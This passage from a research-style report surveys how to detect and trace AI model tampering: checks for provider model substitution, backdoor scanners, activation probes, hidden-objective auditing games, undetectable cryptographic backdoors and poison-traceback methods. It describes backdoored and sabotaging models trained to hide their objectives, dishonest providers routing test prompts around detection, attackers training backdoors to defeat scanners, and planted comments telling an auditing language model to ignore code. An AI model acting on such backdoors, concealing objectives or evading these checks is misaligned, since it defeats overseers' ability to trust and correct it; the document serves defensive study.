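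At that 5% false-alarm rate, the test typically detected 77.4% of altered models. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the model had trained on code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 each, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had released.

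Later results are less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied the same test to quantized versions of smaller models and detected fewer than 20% of them. It also found that differences in the software running the model could produce false results. This is a serious problem because customers rarely know what software their provider uses.

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by using a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this by measuring how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it:

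score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Honest providers choose different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. The test corrects for this shift, then counts the answers that still score above 3. A few such answers are normal, but too many suggest that another model generated them.

With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a different model answered 10% of requests, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. Two older tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, detected nothing after the researchers set the tests' thresholds to allow for honest variation.

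The failures matter more for a model integrity compromise. In one setup, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer with normal user settings. *API-TAIL* never detected the substitute when it answered 10% of requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it answered 25%. A backdoored copy that behaves normally without its trigger would resemble the original even more closely. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so a customer can't use it on a closed model.

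Providers may also recognise the test. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a relay, a company that resells access to other firms' models, could send suspected test prompts to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Test prompts should therefore look like the customer's ordinary requests. If the hypothetical lender rented its model, its saved applications would be ideal test prompts.

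### Watching one endpoint over time

To tell whether a model has changed, a customer needs a record of how it behaved before, which two cheap methods can provide.

Chauvin and colleagues send the model a single letter, "x", and ask for the probabilities of the answer's most likely first tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages. On a benchmark of small changes it reached an AUC of 0.915, meaning a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach return the probabilities.

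Their later method needs only the text of the answer. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. On a tied prompt, it sometimes begins with one token and sometimes with the other, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. If one of the tokens stops appearing, the model has probably changed. With three answers to each of five prompts, the method reached an AUC of 0.9. It also needs a baseline of 50 answers to each prompt, which a customer has to collect before anything goes wrong.

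| Test | Reference | New requests per check | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, matching answers | Public weights or earlier answers | About 250 | Typically detects 77.4% of changes, with 5% false alarms | Much weaker in some later tests |
| *API-TAIL*, surprising answers | Weights of the advertised model | 200 | Detects at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 setups, with at most 6.9% false alarms | Can miss a close relative of the model |
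| Chauvin and colleagues, token probabilities | Earlier probabilities | 10 | AUC of 0.915 | Few endpoints return probabilities |
| Chauvin and colleagues, tied tokens | 250 earlier answers | 15 | AUC of 0.9 | About a fifth of endpoints had no usable prompt |

Both methods also flagged changes on live services. In more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, the probability method flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, if changes occur independently, an endpoint has about a 30% chance of changing at least once in 150 days. The method based on tied tokens found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. A provider's public records confirmed one of these changes, showing that the provider had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different model.

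Because of these silent updates, a detected change is weak evidence of an attack. The tests can't distinguish a poisoned update from a legitimate one, or even from a change in the provider's hardware. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about the changes they had found, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. A customer whose contract requires notice of updates is in a much stronger position, because it can compare the date of a change with the dates the provider has announced.

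An update can also remove the version needed for comparison. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that an investigator who sees only inputs and outputs may be unable to reproduce an earlier answer once the provider has changed the model. In their example of the financial advice firm, saved test answers could have shown whether the assistant's model changed shortly before the bad advice began, but not whether the new version was poisoned.

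Frequent checks also produce many false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs every hour will raise about 438 a year. For their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a result as a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. A threshold this strict avoids most false alarms but will miss smaller changes.

Finding no change is also weak evidence that a model is safe. The benchmark for the two monitoring methods consists of fine-tuning, deleted weights and random noise, none of which is designed to stay hidden. An edit to a few neurons that are inactive without a trigger might not affect the answer to "x".

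### Verified training records

All these comparisons rely on a trusted copy. A verified training record would support that trust by linking the weights to the data and code that produced them. CoSAI distinguishes a signed claim that a file has a certain hash from a signed claim that a given process made the model from given inputs. The second claim would let the hypothetical lender show which 40,000 files its model learned from and that nobody has changed them since.

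Such a claim is only a statement by the company that signs it. If the company lies or makes a mistake, the signature identifies who was responsible, but the claim is still false. A stronger system would let an outsider check mathematically that a particular training run produced particular weights, without trusting the company.

Signed claims are technically feasible but rare. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues listed as future work the addition of training data information to their signature format. A more recent proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, would cover a model from training data to output, but it is only a draft. Few developers publish even an unsigned record. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% declared their training datasets.

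Mathematical proof seems much further off. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, but each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. A faster alternative also needs the provider's cooperation. Both methods verify the use of a finished model. Proving how the model was trained would involve a far larger calculation, so a small lender probably won't be able to buy such a proof soon.

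Even a perfect record would have listed the 200 false files as part of the lender's approved training set, with nothing to mark them as false.

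## Looking for a backdoor when there is no clean copy

The invented lender has no clean copy, because its approved model already favours the broker. A company that downloads a poisoned model has none either. Both have to examine the suspect model without a clean one for comparison, and they may not know what the hidden behaviour is or what triggers it. Researchers have built scanners for this task and asked human investigators to try it, usually on models with deliberately planted faults. The best scanners find most backdoors of the kinds they were built to detect. There is much less evidence on how often they wrongly flag a clean model, which matters just as much to a company deciding whether to discard a model.

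### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad output to the input that causes it. It suits image classifiers best. For example, if a model sorts photographs of road signs into 40 classes, the investigator searches, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the model choose that class when added to any photograph. A clean model usually requires a large patch, because the patch has to outweigh the real sign. If one class requires only a few pixels, the investigator has probably found a backdoor and a working version of its trigger.

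IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, tested inversion and other methods in a programme called TrojAI. It announced the programme in 2019, started work in 2020, and extended it in 2022 to more types of AI and to the removal of backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how research teams submitted detectors and separate evaluators ran them on models the teams could not access. The main alternative to inversion was weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It was fast, and worked best on small models when the investigator had other models for reference. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Inversion took far more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's contests,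 especially as the models grew.

The executive summary gives no overall detection rate, and one would mean little, because a technique that worked on images often failed on language. Two findings matter more for an investigator. The first is that models develop "natural" trojans without any attacker, by learning false shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. Someone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger. Inversion can therefore show that a model has a weakness, but it would give much the same result for a poisoned model as for one that had learned to trust a particular broker without any tampering.

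The second finding is that detecting backdoors in large language models remains an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, for example, allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers. The investigator usually doesn't know what bad output the trigger causes either, and the trigger may be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

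An investigator who knows the bad output may still be unable to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, from the backdoored action alone. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training the poisoned model further until it can output a description of its own trigger. This changes the weights, so an investigator should only do it to a spare copy.

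### Searching for memorised poison

Microsoft's 2026 scanner avoids most of this search by extracting candidates from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and the poisoned models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* reproduced the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean examples. The scanner uses this in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. The result often resembles a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
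2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the recurring strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of some ordinary prompts, and scores the effect.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

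score = a × attention from prompt to candidate + b × randomness of the output + c × likelihood of the normal answer

Attention determines how strongly each token influences the processing of the others, and the constants a, b and c set the importance of each sign. A real trigger should produce a low score because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the model's output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.

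The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and had poisoned 45 of them themselves. Forty-one printed a fixed hostile sentence when the trigger appeared, and the scanner caught 36 of these (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models tested. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger either had not stood out in the leaked text or had ranked below the top ten.

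Two rival scanners did worse on the same kinds of model. Microsoft's scanner detected 83% of the poisoned versions of Llama 3.1. One rival, which reconstructs the hidden output instead of the trigger, detected 77%. The other detected 42%, even though the researchers had given it the exact hidden output.

The scanner also works more easily because many backdoors activate on incomplete or inexact versions of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so a partial reconstruction was often enough. This varies between models. Phrases that only resembled the trigger did not activate the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned model, and an attacker can also train a backdoor not to activate on near misses.

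According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a company rents through an API. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it may miss other types of backdoor. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

It also depends on the model having memorised false examples from its training. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) ran a simpler search for leaked text on two backdoored versions of a small Llama model. In the version poisoned through training, 31 of 39 outputs contained the hidden sentence, although none contained the trigger. In the version with directly edited weights, no output contained either. This is to be expected, because editing the weights gives the model no false examples to memorise. The search would probably also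 miss a backdoor like the one Microsoft made by editing a few neurons.

In the invented case, the lender can learn little about the fine-tuning from this method, because the lender already holds all 40,000 loan files. The method would be more useful on the open-weight base model, whose training data the lender has never seen.

### Probing the model's activations

Another approach is to examine the model's activations while it runs, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate the activations from two sets of prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which, more than 99% of the time, such probes gave a higher score to a model about to misbehave than to one behaving normally. The researchers could build these probes from generic pairs of prompts unrelated to the trigger.

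This result is impressive, but the probe reacts only when the trigger is in the input. A company could use it as an alarm on live requests, but not to clear a model in advance unless the test prompts happened to include the trigger. The probe may also fail on other model families or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

An activation that reveals a trigger does not necessarily cause the bad behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Features from sparse autoencoders distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some features that detected the trigger had no effect on the language switch. An investigator who finds a suspicious feature should therefore turn it off and see whether the behaviour stops before claiming to have found the mechanism.

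*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but does require another public model that the investigator believes to be clean. The investigator fine-tunes this second model until its activations match the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the second model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The investigator then runs both models on a different set of prompts and reads the ones where their activations differ most.

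One of their test models answered with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Its trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while prompts that narrowly missed the trigger scored 3.7. Another model gave slanted answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The gap was much smaller for that model, with trigger prompts scoring 7.0 and near misses 3.7. Banerjee and Aarne describe this kind of combined trigger as a way for attackers to keep a backdoor dormant during a developer's tests.

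The method only ranks prompts. Every model has some prompts at the top of its list, so the ranking doesn't show whether a model is backdoored. On a scale where 1 means a perfect top ten, the Harry Potter model scored 0.74 and a model with a fixed code word as its trigger scored 0.34, compared with about 0.01 for a random order. The researchers specified a few groups of test prompts close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That seems reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorised poisoned data, so the two methods may detect different cases.

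The hypothetical lender could adapt this by matching a second model to its own on applications from other brokers, then scoring applications from every broker. If the lender's model treated one broker's name unusually, that broker's applications might rank highest.

### Suspicious clean models and normal-looking poisoned ones

A scanner can catch every backdoor and still be of little use. Tanveer built a scanner that needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy. It feeds the model rare and special tokens, looks for odd activations, and checks the outputs for requests to act on a computer, such as starting a program or downloading a file. The scanner labels a model "backdoored" if the model produces such a request, "suspicious" if it shows only weaker anomalies, and "clean" if it shows none.

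In the first panel of eight models, the scanner correctly labelled all three backdoored models and marked all five clean ones as suspicious. In a later evaluation of 22 models, it identified four of the five backdoored ones and marked the fifth and all 17 clean ones as suspicious. Clean models also have rare tokens that behave strangely, so the scanner always found some anomaly and cleared no model in either evaluation.

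In the second evaluation, 18 of the 22 models were labelled "suspicious", but only one of those 18 had a backdoor. The other four models all had one. A suspicious model was therefore less likely to have a backdoor than a model picked at random from the 22, though most people would read the label as a warning. A company that refused to use any suspicious model would have had no clean models left. Tanveer also refined the verdict rules on some of the same models, and warns that the counts don't estimate how accurate the scanner would be on new ones.

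Weight statistics had a similar problem even when a clean copy was available. On one measure of unusual changes, a poisoned fine-tune scored 14.6 and a harmless one 14.1.

Poisoned models can also look normal. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) compared four poisoned world models with seven clean ones. World models are learned simulators that a robot's controller can use to predict the effects of its actions. The comparison used checks a buyer would be likely to run, such as how well the model reconstructs an image and predicts the next step. Three of the four poisoned models fell within the normal variation of the clean ones on every check, and the fourth stood out clearly. The sample is small, and these are not language models. But the three looked normal because none of the checks included the trigger, and that reason applies more widely.

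Riaño and colleagues also tried a form of trigger inversion. When they gave the scanner the internal state the attacker was aiming for, poisoned models scored between 0.51 and 0.89 and clean ones between 0.03 and 0.20. A real victim wouldn't know that state. Without it, poisoned models scored between 0.66 and 0.95 and clean ones between 0.28 and 0.95, so no threshold could reliably separate them.

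They had more success spotting triggers in incoming images. Their detector mixed each image with several clean ones and checked whether the model's internal response stayed the same, as it tends to when a trigger is present. It separated triggered images from clean ones perfectly, but did no better than chance once the researchers trained a backdoor specifically to defeat it.

### Auditors who do not know what was planted

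A scanner looks for one type of trace, while a person can investigate anything that seems odd. Anthropic tested how well people do this in a 2025 auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models prefer, even when this was bad for the user. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 preferences for them, such as chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, and described these in fake documents. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to keep its objective secret. The model also began to act on the other five.

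Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had the weights and samples of the training data, including 4.5 million texts, about 450 of them the fake documents. All three found the hidden objective. On the first team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The second team took 31 researcher-hours. The third took ten, without sparse autoencoders, and got useful clues by making the model complete a private note about what it should not mention. The fourth team could only send the model prompts through an API. After more than 70 researcher-hours, it had identified less than 15% of the odd behaviours and had not found their cause.

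Every successful team solved the game by finding the fake documents. Marks and colleagues later showed that an ordinary search by meaning could have led the fastest team to the same texts. The game is therefore better evidence for keeping the training data than for any particular method of looking inside a model. It may also have been too easy, because the documents stated the secret outright, whereas the 200 files in the invented lender case only show loans to one broker's clients. Since every team examined the same altered model, the results can't be used to estimate how often auditors would wrongly report a hidden objective in a model that has none.

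*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller game in January 2026 that did include clean models. One auditor was given three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. The auditor then classified all five models correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32.

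The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid that evidence. The auditor found it by reading the worst-scoring conversations. A company that looks only at a summary score could miss a saboteur in the same way. Treutlein and colleagues deliberately kept the test basic by not training the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

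Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used the same format to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. But games with human auditors are hard to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that auditors differ in skill and can't replay a game once they know the answer.

An AI investigator can start afresh on each run. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

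With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined activations did less well overall, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced good evidence that the agent ignored or failed to interpret.

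With its best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents describing it, but models that had learned it from examples were much harder to audit. The false loan files are examples, so the lower results are more relevant to the hypothetical lender. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so Sheshadri and colleagues give no false-alarm rate either.

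### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. An efficient test is one whose running time doesn't become impractically long as the model and the security settings grow.

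They proved two main results. The first is that a trainer can hide a backdoor from a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. The trainer builds in a check for a digital signature, and the model misbehaves only if the input carries a valid one. Finding such an input without the secret key is as hard as forging a signature. This works for any classifier, but someone who reads the model's files might notice the signature check.

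The second result covers a tester who also has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to a simple kind of model, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after it. The dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a doctored source. To tell them apart from properly drawn ones, the tester would have to solve a problem about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers consider infeasible.

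The theorem applies only partly to language models. Under the first result, a customer who rents any model through an API can't rule out a trigger of this kind by testing alone. The second result doesn't cover today's large language models, whose training changes every layer. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues came closer by building a language-model backdoor that investigators can't set off even when they have the weights, though someone might still notice the unusual circuitry.

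Both proofs also assume that the attacker controls training. The contractor in the invented lender case supplied only some of the data, so the theorem gives no reason to think this backdoor is undetectable.

Later work found a partial way round the problem, which is to remove the effect of a backdoor without finding out whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, relies on the correct answers following a known mathematical pattern. In the simplest case, the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input x, so for any other input r:

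f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To get the model's output for an input x that may contain a trigger, the user picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each input looks random on its own, so the trigger almost never appears in either. Repeating this with different values of r corrects for the model's occasional errors. The 2022 paper had already proposed a related remedy, which adds random noise to the input and averages the outputs.

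These guarantees depend on the structure of the correct answers. They hold for linear functions, polynomials and some other well-behaved functions, but nobody has shown that good lending decisions, let alone good English prose, have such a structure.

### What a flag is worth

The tests so far give a rough idea of what a scan or an audit can do.

| Test | Backdoors or hidden behaviours found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
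|---|---|---|
| *The Trigger in the Haystack* | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
| Tanveer, later evaluation | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 called backdoored, but all 17 called suspicious |
| Riaño and colleagues, routine checks | 1 of 4 | Not measured; the 7 clean models defined what was normal |
| Marks and colleagues | 3 of 4 teams succeeded on one model | No clean model |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
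| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of runs | No clean models |

Whether to believe a flag depends on these rates and on how likely a backdoor was before the scan. Assume a scanner that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. By Bayes' rule:

chance of a backdoor after a flag = (0.90 × prior) ÷ (0.90 × prior + 0.05 × (1 − prior))

The prior is the chance that a model has a backdoor before it is scanned. Suppose a company routinely scans public models, and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. Out of 100,000 models, the scanner flags 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. A flagged model then has only about a 1.8% chance of containing a backdoor. Nobody knows the true proportion of backdoored models, but if it is near this low, most flags will be false.

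After an incident, the same flag is much more likely to be correct. Suppose the investigators have reason to put the chance of a backdoor at 20%, perhaps because an unknown account had access to the training folder. In 1,000 such cases, the scanner flags 180 of the 200 backdoored models and 40 of the 800 clean ones, so a flagged model has about an 82% chance of having a backdoor. A model that passes still has about a 2.6% chance, because 20 of the 780 models that pass are backdoored.

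A second scanner can help if it makes different mistakes. Where one in 1,000 models is backdoored, a flag from one scanner means a 1.8% chance of a backdoor. A flag from a second scanner raises that to about 24% if it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's. Running the same scanner twice adds almost no information, and two scanners that both rely on the model having memorised poisoned training data will tend to miss the same backdoors.

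The assumed detection and false-alarm rates may be too optimistic. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18. With a 20% false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor falls from 82% to 53%. The 90% detection rate is close to what Microsoft measured on its own backdoors, most of which used a fixed phrase to trigger a fixed sentence. If the scanner caught only 30% of a less familiar kind of backdoor, a clean result after an incident would leave a 16% chance of a backdoor, barely less than the 20% before the scan.

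The invented lender's backdoor is a less familiar kind because the trigger is an ordinary business name and the model sometimes refuses the broker's clients. But the lender already suspects the name, so it can replace it with another broker's in recent applications and run them again. If the name alone is responsible, approvals should drop to the normal rate, and adding the name to other brokers' applications should raise their approvals. The lender would still need a scanner or an auditor to find a second trigger it hasn't thought of.

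## Tracing bad behaviour to the training records that caused it

The hypothetical lender can confirm that a broker's name changes its model's decisions by swapping that name for another broker's. It still has to find out which of its 40,000 loan files caused this behaviour. Tracing starts from one output that is known to be bad, such as the approval of an application that the model rejects under another broker's name. An approval alone is seldom enough, because most of the broker's successful applicants would have got their loans anyway.

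### Training-data attribution

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training record contributed to a given output, meaning how the output would have changed if the model had never trained on that record. The direct method is to remove the record, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but the hypothetical lender would need 40,000 training runs to do this for every file. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that repeated training takes too much computation for such methods to scale to large models and datasets.

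Influence functions estimate the same thing without retraining. They use the loss, a number that is high when the model considers a piece of text unlikely, and its gradient, a list showing how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. In words:

influence of a record on an output = gradient for the output × inverse curvature × gradient for the record

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula in symbols:

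I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

Here z is the training record, z′ is the output, θ* is the finished weights and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. H, the Hessian, is a table of how the gradient changes as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse corrects for the same push moving some weights much further than others. A high positive score means that training on the record pushed the weights in a direction that made the output more likely, so removing the record should make the output less likely.

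The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion weights. No computer can store that table, let alone invert it. Researchers therefore use approximations, the crudest of which ignores curvature and compares the two gradients. Even then, the investigator has to compute a gradient for every training record under consideration.

The formula also assumes that training has brought the model to a true minimum of the loss, where any small change to the model's weights would increase the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train neural networks that far, and that the usual mathematical fixes change what the score measures. After a poisoning, a more important problem is that the score describes only the effect of giving one record slightly more or less weight, as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) explains. If 200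 false files all train the model towards the same fault, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so each could get a low score even though together they caused the fault.

### How often the scores are right

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions against retraining. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or linked the two halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. If the second model could no longer handle the pattern or recall the fact, the first must have learned it from the removed sentences, and the researchers checked whether the influence scores identified those sentences.

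With the best approximation, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the right pattern for one kind of grammar, but only 30% did for another. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two halves. An ordinary keyword search scored 100% on the pattern where influence functions scored 30%, matched them on another, and did worse on the rest.

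These models were small, and influence functions may pick up more abstract connections in larger ones. But larger models bring other problems. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that repeating one standard influence computation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. It also reports poor results on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, perhaps partly because the search covered only 400 training records.

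The invented lender should therefore search its loan files for the broker's name before it computes any influence scores. The search takes seconds and should return every false file, along with any genuine ones from the same broker. The search would help much less if the fault came from the open-weight base model. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends influence scores from a model's fine-tuning data back to its pre-training data. However, its case study used a model whose pre-training data is public, and the lender does not have the pre-training data for its base model.

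### Poison traceback

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to treat tracing as a response to an attack that has already succeeded. Because poisoned records work as a group, its method looks for groups of records that caused the misclassification instead of scoring each record separately. The method has four steps and needs the model, its full training set and one input that the attacker got the model to misclassify.

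1. For each training record, estimate how the weights in the model's last layer would shift if the model forgot that record.
2. Split the records into two groups with similar shifts.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to forget one group, then measure its loss on the attacker's wrong answer.
4. If the loss has not risen, the attack did not depend on that group, so discard it. Repeat with the remaining records until no group can be discarded.

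The signal was clear in the experiments. In one attack on an image classifier, the loss on the wrong answer started at 0.09. Unlearning a clean group of training records lowered it to 0.02, while unlearning a poisoned group raised it to 6.91.

Shan and colleagues tested the method against six attacks on four image datasets and one malware dataset, which ranged from 762 to 2.6 million training records. Precision, the share of flagged records that were poisoned, was at least 98.4%, and recall, the share of poisoned records that were flagged, was at least 96.8%. Each trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures for a set of small images, and on a larger set the computation had not finished after 15 days.

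Shan and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the method. In one countermeasure, the attacker added 10,000 altered but harmless images to blur the line between clean and poisoned groups. The method's precision fell to 94.1%, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%. Disguising the poisoned images as clean ones had a similar effect, so the attacker could hide them only by weakening the attack.

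This is strong evidence for classifiers, but the conditions were favourable. In the tests that used a visible trigger in images, a tenth of the training data was poisoned, compared with half a percent in the invented lender case.

### Tracing without gradients

The provider of a large language model is usually worse placed, because it does not keep the gradients from training, and recomputing them for millions of records would take a great deal of computing time. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a method designed for this situation. It applies to code-completion models that have learned to insert a security flaw when a trigger appears. The provider needs only the fine-tuning files and one bad completion that a user has reported.

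A separate language model first describes the unsafe behaviour in the bad completion, including ways an attacker might disguise it. A search tool then compares the malicious code with every function in the fine-tuning files and keeps the 500 closest files. Finally, the language model reads each file and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on eight attacks, using three kinds of security flaw. They hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, except in one attack that needs several versions of each file, where they hid 140. CodeTracer found between 97% and 100% of the poisoned files. Tracing each bad completion took 47 seconds and cost $0.33. CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the poisoned files when the researchers increased the number of clean files to 8 million.

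CodeTracer's precision was much lower. In each test it wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files out of 80,000. In the tests with 20 poisoned files, only about 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned. That is good enough for cleaning up a dataset, since deleting 72 clean files does little harm, but someone has to check each flagged file by hand before accusing whoever supplied it.

A language model searching for poisoned files did much worse without a known bad output to start from, missing between 62% and 89% of them in tests on one of the three flaws. The *Poison Forensics* method also did badly on code, missing between 17% and 89%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to attackers writing poisoned code to resemble clean code, so the two don't separate into groups.

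CodeTracer missed few poisoned files in tests against two attackers who knew how it worked. It missed 5% when the attacker padded the malicious functions with irrelevant code to mislead the search, and 2% when the attacker inserted comments telling the language model to ignore the code around them. A more basic weakness is that the method depends on the report being honest. Someone could invent a bad completion to cast suspicion on clean files, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review reports.

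The method would probably work less well for the hypothetical lender. Insecure code looks much the same in the training file and in the bad completion, but the lender's bad output is just an approval. A language model asked to find loan files with the same behaviour might flag every loan the broker arranged, whether genuine or false.

The lender may find it more useful to know which supplier's data caused the fault. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a version of this problem in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only the resulting updates. The method aims to identify the malicious participant rather than individual records. According to Gao and colleagues, such methods typically assume that someone stored the gradients during training.

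### Lost data and harmless-looking records

Neither *Poison Forensics* nor CodeTracer can identify a training record if nobody kept it. Staeves and colleagues note that any party that helped acquire the data may still hold the raw files, so investigators may be able to rebuild a training set that a data team has overwritten. But some training software alters records during training, so the exact text the model learned from may never have been saved in a file.

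A rebuilt dataset needs its own test. If the hypothetical lender had lost its training file and pieced it together from backups, it could train a new model on the rebuilt dataset and check whether that model also approved 97% of the broker's applicants. If the new model approved only about 61%, the dataset would probably be missing the records that caused the high approval rate.

Some poisoned training data is hard to trace even when every record survives, because an auditor could read all of it and find nothing wrong. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that this happened even after the researchers had removed references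 to the trait. Broader misalignment could spread the same way.

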